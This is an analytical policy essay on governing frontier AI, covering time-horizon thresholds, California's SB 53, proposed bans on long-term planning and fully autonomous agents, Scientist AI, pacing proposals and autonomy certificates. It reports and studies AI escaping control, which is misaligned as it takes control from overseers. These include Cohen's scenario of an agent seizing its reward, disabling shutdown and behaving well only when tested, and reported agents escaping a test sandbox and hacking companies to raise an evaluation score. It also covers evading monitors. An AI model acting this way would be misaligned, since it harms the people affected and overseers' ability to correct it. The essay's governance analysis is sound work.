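Good safeguards can take months to build, so developers need some idea of when they will need them. One measure they can use is a model's time horizon, which METR estimates by giving models tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. METR usually reports the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a person takes, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes.

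Suppose a framework requires stronger security once a company's models reach a horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(40 / 12) = 1.74

Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Wait | Date reached |
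|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | About 5 months | July 2026 |
| 4 months | Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | About 11 months | January 2027 |

METR published the first and last of these doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Every row has the same starting point and target, but the dates are six months apart, so a company that planned for the slowest trend could be that late. The choice of trend affects the date more than small measurement errors do. If the true starting figure were 20% lower, the date at the four-month rate would be only about five weeks later.

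All three dates assume that progress continues at a steady rate, so a company would need to redo the sum with each new model.

### Why a 40-hour trigger would not work yet

On the two faster trends, models should already have reached a time horizon of 40 hours, but METR's tests could not have confirmed it. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

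To find the 50% point, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A reliable fit requires enough long tasks on which the model often fails. When a model solves nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If a model solved three of five tasks longer than 16 hours, its success rate on them would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. Adding long tasks is expensive, because timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work.

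Neither a regulator nor a developer could therefore prove whether a model had crossed a 40-hour threshold. Corrections to the method could also change a model's legal status. In March 2026 METR fixed a problem in its analysis that had inflated recent models' values, and some fell by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower a model's value from 45 hours to 36, so the law would no longer cover it.

Lawmakers could apply the duty whenever a developer cannot show that its model is below the threshold, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This would be better than choosing a trigger that METR can measure, such as eight hours, because leading models passed that level by early 2026. It would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests. A harmless model could still fall under the rule if there were too few long tasks to test it with, so the duty should be an audit rather than a ban.

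A time horizon is also only a rough guide to danger. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model might complete a week's worth of routine programming without being able to break into a well-defended network. It would make more sense to use the horizon to decide which models need closer testing, and to base the stricter duties on the results of those tests.

### Resilience instead of forecasts

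Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policy should not depend on such forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because people and organisations had to adapt. On this view, a model's test results are a poor guide to its effects. They add that experts disagree about what future models will do, so the safest policies are those that would help no matter who is right.

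Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience. Governments would strengthen the defences that limit misuse and help society recover from it, and would mostly regulate AI where people use it. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user plans to sell a product or steal passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They also warn that confining powerful models to a few companies could make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies' safeguards.

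This argument is strong for fraud and disinformation, where defences can improve with experience. It is weaker when an attack can spread faster than the defence. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in software that 5,000 hospitals use. The supplier needs two weeks to write a fix, and the hospitals need six months to install it. If everyone gets the model on the first day, attackers have most of that time to exploit the flaw. A capability threshold that leads the developer to give defenders access first makes the hospitals more resilient.

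Slow adoption by ordinary businesses also offers little protection when the likely users are criminals or the developers themselves, who can use a new model immediately. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that rules on use bind people who are willing to follow them.

This objection is much stronger against SB 1047, which would have banned risky releases, than against SB 53, the law California enacted. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are central to SB 53, and both produce evidence that is useful whichever forecast is right.

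### Cost and self-assessment

Industry groups object to the cost of complying with different rules in different states. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast notes, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers all state AI laws, and most of the bills proposed in 2025, according to CBS News, dealt with matters like deepfakes and chatbot disclosure.

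The figure is not much help in judging SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Cost would have been a better argument against SB 1047's audits, although that bill exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train.

Self-assessment is the more serious weakness. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU can fine model providers up to 3%.

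Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it makes lying risky. The law bars large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks, and staff who work on safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who saw a manager ignore a test result is probably better informed than an inspector who reads only a summary. But if the company set its threshold too high, ignoring the danger may not violate the framework. The employee would then have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger.

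Audits would help more, but they would also need a standard for judging the thresholds. Under the June draft in the House, auditors would have had full access to a company's records, staff and systems, but would only have checked whether it had followed its own plan. To judge the thresholds too, they would need a minimum standard for every company, such as a rule that any model able to carry out a certain set of cyberattacks counts as Critical. The auditors would have to replace those attacks as models improved, and keep them secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail at them.

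## Proposals to prohibit or slow particular kinds of AI

California's SB 53 relies on safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Some researchers think governments should instead forbid certain kinds of AI, as treaties already forbid some weapons. Others want governments and companies to be able to slow development. Different proposals target agents that plan far ahead, agents that run their own code, agents in general, and superintelligence or the automated research that might produce it.

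### Agents that plan far ahead

In April 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published "Regulating advanced artificial agents" in the journal *Science*. The paper concerns "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs), algorithms designed to produce plans and favour those predicted to better serve a goal over a long period. A summary by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), quotes the core proposal: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". The paper also proposes that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

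The main example is an agent that learns by reinforcement. During training it receives a numerical reward for good results, and the training software adjusts it to increase that reward. How far ahead it plans depends partly on its discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now has a present value of γ^t.

| Steps until the reward | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
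|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Suppose the agent can take a reward of 10 now or work for 100 steps towards a reward of 20. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the later reward is worth about 7.3 now, so the agent takes the 10. With a factor of 0.999, it is worth about 18.1, so the agent waits.

Cohen explained why patience could be dangerous in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. His argument has four steps:

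1. A sufficiently advanced agent of this kind will be very good at obtaining reward.
2. It may obtain more by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward than by doing its task. If a person types in its score, for example, it could take over the keyboard.
3. Once it controls the reward, its main remaining incentive is to stop anyone from interrupting it. The chance of an interruption never falls quite to zero, so the agent always has a reason to remove another threat, including the people who could switch it off.
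4. Nobody can safely find out by testing whether a particular agent would do this.

The planning horizon matters because taking control requires effort now and the benefits come later. The argument also assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, considers the possibility of tampering with its reward, and has some course of action that would succeed. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless or even wonderful, but says nobody knows how to build one reliably.

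The fourth step is the reason for a ban instead of a safety test. If testers give the agent a real opportunity to escape, it may take it. If the opportunity is fake and the agent recognises the test, it has a reason to behave well until its release, so passing the test would not show that it is safe.

Suppose a regulator thinks an agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe agent always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes only if it recognises that it is being tested. If a dangerous agent has a 10% chance of recognising the test, a pass lowers the probability that the agent is dangerous from 50% to about 9%. If the chance is 90%, a pass lowers the probability only to about 47%.

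Developers still learn a lot when an agent fails a test, and many agents do not recognise every test. Cohen replies that a testing method could work for years, supported by hundreds of papers, and then stop working once agents can recognise it as a test. Tests can also be unsafe before agents can do that. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to improve their score on a cyber evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

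Cohen also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones, as Etzioni and Etzioni hoped their "AI Guardians" would. If the supervisors also seek reward, an agent that has seized control can offer them more of it than people can.

To enforce the ban, Cohen would put the definition of a long-term planning agent into law. Regulators would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, and estimate the computation and type of training needed to produce them. Systems below a compute threshold would be exempt. He did not set the threshold, but thought it might exceed 10^30 operations, which is 10,000 times California's threshold. Systems that purely imitate people would also be exempt, because he expected even a perfect imitator to act no more competently than the people it copies.

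That exemption was easier to apply in 2024, when Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners but "not very strong ones". Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so few leading models would qualify as pure imitators. He also thinks retraining an imitator could plausibly unlock abilities it had not shown.

A limit on the discount factor would be easy to get around. A developer could set the factor at 0.9 and reward the agent each day for its progress, as estimated by another model, towards a goal a year away. The agent would appear short-sighted while working towards a distant goal. The length of a time step also matters, since 100 steps might take less than two minutes or more than three months.

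Cohen has proposed a kind of agent that could be designed to have a short horizon. It talks to a person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it receives before the door opens. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, so the agent gains no reward by influencing events outside. Cohen admits that it would be inconvenient for businesses that need constant contact with the outside world.

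### Agents that run their own code

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risk rises as people give AI agents more control. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into the company in 2026. The table applies the paper's five levels of autonomy to software that handles a shop's refunds.

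| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | Summarises a complaint for staff |
| Router | Which fixed path the program follows | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Checks the order, asks for a photo and issues a refund |
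| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to investigate the customer |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" would forbid only the highest level of agent autonomy it describes, at which an agent can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". At lower levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can leave out any that contact outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create the missing function.

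Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, industry surveys, news reports and marketing for agents, then weighed the benefits and risks for 14 values. They think more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, and its results more relevant to the user. It could also save lives, for example by letting a robot defuse a bomb. But an agent that can buy things through a user's bank account can also empty it, and an agent that can read messages and post on social media could publish private information.

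Errors also build up when nobody checks each step. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, while partly autonomous systems offer a better balance of the two. But they gathered arguments and examples and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so their review gives little evidence that the danger jumps at the last level instead of rising steadily. Their view of the benefits also looks less convincing now. An agent has to run its code to check that it works, and AI models write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

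Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case shows the value of a human check before an irreversible act, which even a simple program might trigger. It has less to do with whether the program can write new code.

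An inspector could easily check whether a system can run code it has written, but would find it harder to judge whether that code stays within "predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a computer with no internet access is at the top level because it writes new code, even though people have set its limits. A firm could also require an employee to approve each program before it runs. The criterion limits agency (the range of actions available) at least as much as autonomy.

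Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that general AI could help with climate change and hunger, and that it would have to be fully autonomous. They answer that if anyone builds it, people should always keep some control over it. They also recommend reliable override systems and new ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits.

### A system that answers questions instead of acting

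Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also propose an alternative to agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" estimates the probability that an answer is true. Citing the precautionary principle, they argue that developers should not risk losing control of superintelligent agents before they understand that risk, because the loss could be catastrophic and irreversible and its likelihood is unknown.

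In their account, a system needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals, meaning that it prefers one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a program trained only to predict the weather accurately has no preference about whether it rains. Removing any one of the three properties should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to output probabilities.

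The system has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses them to answer questions. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is, then averages the theories' predictions.

Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical will damage a water plant. Two equally simple theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a 90% chance of damage and the other 2%. The system would average the two and report 46%. A system trained to settle on a single theory might report 2%. An operator who rejects any plan with more than a 5% chance of damage would reject the chemical based on the first estimate but not the second.

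Bengio and colleagues add several protections against hidden goals. The system learns from a fixed dataset, gets no reward for changing the world, and keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the system's answer, which matters for predictions such as an election forecast that could change how people vote.

The preference for simple theories should also make hidden agendas less likely. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial weight, so a theory that needs ten extra bits to specify a hidden agenda would start out 1,024 times less likely. This argument applies to an ideal calculation, which a neural network can only approximate. Researchers have so far tried the main methods only on fairly small theories in particular fields. Bengio and colleagues say that accuracy should improve with more computation, but they have not yet shown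 this at the scale of a frontier model.

One objection is that a predictor becomes an agent once someone puts it in a loop with tools. Suppose a short program queries the predictor for the email most likely to persuade a supplier to cut its prices. The program sends that email, adds the supplier's reply to the next query and repeats the process. The predictor provides the intelligence, the email account provides the ability to act, and the program provides the goal and the memory. Someone could use the same loop to plan a cyberattack. An excellent predictor might make agents more dangerous, because a weak agent could use it to plan.

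Bengio and colleagues discuss this objection. They would use a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to estimate the chance that a question or answer would lead to harm and block it if that chance exceeds a set limit. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it guards. They acknowledge that technical measures cannot solve the problem without laws and treaties.

A regulator could inspect the training code to check whether the predictor learned from real-world rewards or keeps a memory. But approving the predictor would not cover a loop that a customer builds around it, so the rule would also have to apply to the complete system. The guardrail helps only if the customer cannot remove it, so in practice the developer probably has to keep the predictor on its own servers.

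### Superintelligence and the pace of AI research

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would stay in force until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably". A signatory writing in Asia Times stresses that the statement calls for a ban, whereas campaigners in 2023 asked for a temporary pause.

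According to a later newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, the statement had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the computer scientists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, and political figures as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The institute argues that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without adequate safeguards or public consent, and that AI tools could provide great benefits without that technology. It lists dangers ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction, so people can support the statement without accepting Cohen's argument about reward.

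Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do rather than how it is designed, so nobody can test for it before training. By the time a test confirms it, a company has already built the prohibited system. An enforceable ban would have to stop something earlier, such as a training run above a certain size. The statement also doesn't say who would judge whether a consensus exists. Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk at all, so agreement on how to control superintelligence could take a very long time.

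In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies ask for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they want the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day it was published, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

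The signatories worry about companies competing while AI speeds up AI research. If independent testing takes three months and a company produces a new model every year, testers can finish well before the next one. But if automation cuts the gap between models to two months, the company will have a newer model before testers finish with the old one. A company that waits for them may fall behind its competitors, so the signatories want an international mechanism that could slow everyone together.

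Support for such a mechanism had grown before the letter. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). After the July break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. His proposal resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience, except that it would delay attackers' tools while defenders prepare.

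Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposes three steps, according to the news agency ANI: place independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

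A regulator would still have to decide what counts as automated AI development. Counting the lines of code a model writes would be a poor measure, because an engineer may direct a model that writes all of them. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement depends partly on how fast its models improve. The speed of improvement is closer to the signatories' concern, but to measure it a regulator would have to compare successive models and see the company's internal records.

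### Where the boundaries fall

The proposals would treat the same system very differently.

| System | Ban on long-term planners | Ban on full autonomy | Prohibition on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A highly capable trading agent trained to maximise profit over ten years, with fixed tools | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed unless it is superintelligent |
| A coding agent trained on ten-minute tasks that runs any code it writes | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
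| A Scientist AI that outperforms every human scientist | Allowed | Allowed | Possibly forbidden |

The last row matters because Bengio supports both Scientist AI and the prohibition, yet one intended use of Scientist AI is to help build safer superintelligence. These positions are compatible if Scientist AI does not count as superintelligence, or if it produces evidence that could support a scientific consensus. The statement is too short to determine whether either condition holds.

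An alternative is to regulate what agents do. Osogami (2025), in *Position*, argues that training compute is an inadequate measure for agents whose abilities come mainly from computation while they are running, and would instead base the rules on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. Renting a server, copying files and creating an account are ordinary actions, but an agent that copies its own files to a server it has rented and gives itself a new account, all without a person's approval, may be trying to escape. Monitoring software could look for such sequences, but only once the agent exists and has begun to act. By Cohen's argument, a sufficiently capable agent might also avoid any sequence that it knew would trigger an alarm.

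Cohen doesn't expect anyone to define dangerous planners precisely soon, and says that governments cannot safely wait for a precise definition. If he is right about the danger, a crude rule is better than none. But a less precise rule depends more on where regulators set its compute threshold, which he did not specify.

### The benefits people would lose

Cohen accepts that his ban would stop some harmless agents. This drawback is worse because his argument about testing implies that the developer of a safe agent could not prove its safety by passing a test. The developer would have to wait for better theory, and Cohen thinks governments should relax the ban once that theory exists. The proposal by Mitchell and colleagues would stop fewer harmless agents, since companies could still sell agents that choose among approved tools.

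Bengio and colleagues reply that many of the most valuable uses of AI do not need an agent. Scientist AI could suggest hypotheses and identify the experiment that would reduce uncertainty most, which human researchers could then run. This seems plausible for medical research but much less so for a program that has to block a cyberattack within a second. They would allow some agents with narrow training and a limited range of actions, such as self-driving cars, and would have Scientist AI check their actions.

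Slowing AI development would mostly delay its benefits rather than remove them. If AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 100 years, a one-year pause would give up about 1% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Surveys that Bengio and colleagues cite found that many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. At a 10% risk, the pause would need to remove only about a tenth of the risk. This calculation depends on researchers using the year to make AI safer, and even if they did, the delay would harm patients who needed a new medicine that year.

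### Competition between companies and states

Every proposal faces the objection that a careful country would lose to a careless one. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented payoffs for two countries, with country A's first in each cell.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 3.

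An agreement can work if cheating is likely enough to be detected. Suppose A promises to slow down but secretly races, and B detects this with probability p and starts racing too. A's expected payoff is 4 − 3p, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise if p is greater than one third, so detection doesn't have to be perfect. But if racing alone were worth 10 points, A would still gain by cheating unless the chance of detection was above about 78%. Inspections therefore have to be more reliable when people expect advanced AI to be more valuable.

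Bengio and colleagues also think global coordination is the only solution, and argue that it would be easier if countries could get most of AI's benefits from safer systems. In the example, such systems would increase what a country gains by slowing down. Cohen suggests treaties with measures to verify compliance, and hardware restrictions for countries that will not join. The restrictions might gain time, but they could also convince the excluded countries that their rivals are racing.

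Governments have so far moved towards talks and voluntary commitments. In late September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to the Associated Press, six large technology companies then signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls and outside auditors, which does not require them to slow down. After Trump's summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel and dialogue could lead to the kind of cooperation requested in the July letter, but neither country agreed to a limit.

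The AI Kill Switch Act in the US House comes closer to a pacing tool because it would let the government order a slowdown. But it would be only an American law, and its exception for structured tests could cover some of the research the signatories worry about.

### Verification

Large training runs are fairly easy to detect. A modern AI chip can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second, and developers might use 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips three months. Inspectors could look for that many chips in one place, or for the electricity they use.

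Inspectors could not tell from outside what the chips were doing. Changing a discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an agent plan ten times further ahead, but it only takes editing one number in a file, and the agent can train on the same hardware. After training, the agent's owner could also add the ability to run new code, or build a loop around a predictor. To detect any of these changes, an inspector would have to see the training code, the rewards and the finished product.

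Outsiders currently have very little of this access. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*) that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations, nobody outside the companies could discover, reproduce or check what had happened. A treaty inspector would face the same problem in a country with fewer independent researchers and journalists.

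Amodei's embedded evaluators could help by comparing a company's actual reward settings with those it had declared. But Anthropic and OpenAI offered this access voluntarily. A company secretly training a forbidden agent would be unlikely to invite an evaluator in, so a prohibition would need to give evaluators the right to enter without an invitation.

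## Levels of autonomy and certificates for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues would forbid only the most autonomous agents, which leaves open how autonomous the others should be. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat this as the designer's decision. With the same model and tools, a developer can build an agent to consult its user constantly or not at all. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, which the Mills Review later applied to British financial firms, and proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

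### One agent at five levels

Each level takes its name from the user's role. To show what changes between levels, Feng and colleagues use the same agent and the same request at every level. The agent can operate a computer's screen, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the user's computer. The user asks for help with the question of how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

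| User's role | What the agent does | When it turns to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | It acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion |
| 2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Throughout, and the user can edit its work or take over |
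| 3: Consultant | Plans and does most of the research | It asks which topics to explore further and whether its sources are reliable |
| 4: Approver | Chooses the sources, the datasets and the report's format | It asks for passwords, and for approval of consequential actions |
| 5: Observer | Produces the finished report, with its own data analysis and charts | Never, though the user can read a log and switch it off |

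The levels are easiest to tell apart when the agent runs into a problem, such as an article it cannot open without a subscription. A level 2 agent tells the user, who decides whether to skip the article. A level 4 agent asks for a password if there is a login screen and otherwise skips the article. A level 5 agent finds a way around the problem by itself.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it. A level 4 agent decides on a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm.

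Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for tasks with many minor decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Level 5 could still make sense in a sealed environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

### What a certificate would cover

An autonomy certificate would be a digital document that states the maximum level of autonomy for an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. Other developers and agents could read it before working with that agent.

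To get a certificate, the developer would give the certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This resembles the safety case in the UN rules on driverless cars, except that the developer uses it to argue that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. For the research agent at level 3, the evidence might include records of several hundred runs in which the agent showed the user its plan and waited for comments. The certifying body could be a company, a government institute or a non-profit such as METR. It would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

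Certificates could help testers decide what to examine. Testers might focus on long-term planning in a level 4 or 5 agent, and on how the agent decides when to ask the user in a level 2 or 3 agent. Certificates could also help developers who combine agents. If every agent is at level 1, they all wait for instructions, and if every agent is at level 5, the system may be hard to steer or audit.

The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's specifications or environment. For example, a new tool that edits databases creates situations in which the agent may need to ask for approval. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. As with the FDA's change control plans, the reviewer should compare each version with the original, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed.

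The scheme also has a gap because it defines a user as any person or AI that gives the agent its initial request. A level 3 agent could therefore comply with its certificate by consulting another AI agent, without involving a person. A regulator who wanted human oversight would have to certify the whole chain of agents and find out where a person is involved.

### How assisted evaluation assigns a level

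Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help:

1. The testers choose a set of tasks and a success threshold, T.
2. They run the agent without any help. If its success rate reaches T, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, they run it again with a user who approves or rejects actions, as at level 4.
4. They increase the user's involvement by one level per round until the agent reaches T.
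5. They read the record of what the user did and assign the level that matches it.

The user can be a person or another AI. A level 1 result takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the research agent answers 50 questions about the economy.

| Round | User's involvement | Sound reports |
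|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| 3 | Also gives advice | 46 of 50 (92%) |

The same results put the agent at level 3 if T is 90%, level 4 if T is 75%, and level 5 if T is 60%. Feng and colleagues don't say what T should be, so whoever chooses it also strongly influences the level. If T is 90%, an agent whose true success rate with advice is exactly 90% would fall short by chance in about 38% of such tests.

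### Needing help and asking for it

A more basic problem is that this procedure measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is about how much help it is designed to seek. Two hypothetical agents illustrate the difference.

The first agent has an excellent model, and its developer built it to request approval before every download. If the testers switch off these requests so that it can run alone, it succeeds and is rated level 5, although in normal use it would constantly ask for approval.

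The other agent has a weak model and accepts help but never asks for it. It fails alone and succeeds only when a user corrects its plan, so it gets a rating of level 2 or 3. In normal use, nobody would know that its plan needed correcting. This rating error is the more dangerous one, because the rating suggests that an unreliable agent is closely supervised.

A better model would also raise an agent's rating even if the developer kept every approval step. That conflicts with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability. Feng and colleagues say that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", which is closer to their definition. But in their procedure the user provides more help each round whether or not the agent asks for it.

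Assisted evaluation is still useful for finding out how much supervision an agent needs. If an agent needs advice to reach T but its developer designed it only to seek approval, it isn't ready for sale at level 4. The certifying body could test the design separately by creating situations in which the agent should stop and ask. As in the weapons trials, 300 such tests without a failure would be good evidence that the agent fails to ask in less than 1% of these situations.

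Another option is to inspect the software that runs the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring this code without a live test, which avoids some of the cost and risk. For instance, an inspector could see whether the software blocks a payment until someone approves it or the model is merely instructed to ask for approval. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but note that it doesn't capture how the agent and user interact.

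### How much autonomy users grant

A designer may also have less control over autonomy than the scheme assumes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The same product therefore operated close to level 4 for some people and to level 5 for others. A certificate would have to cover the most permissive setting, or the developer would have to remove it.

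The study offers some support for treating autonomy as separate from capability. Claude Code usually worked for less than a minute before stopping, but its longest uninterrupted stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". If so, a certifying body would need both tests before an agent's release and data on how people use it afterward.

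Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that governments should not require approval of every action. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures show that users steer the agent's work, but give little evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous action.

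People also give AI this freedom in consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a Stanford group's study of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations but delegated consequential tasks in over half.

### Do people catch errors when they approve?

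A level 4 agent is safer than a level 5 agent only if the user pays attention to what they approve. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem. They also concede that the two carry similar risks if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on whether users reject dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

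This result calls for caution because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But Anthropic's actual users approve 97% of requests, which is consistent with people clicking without reading, though most of the requests are probably harmless.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action separately let through about 40% of those seven.

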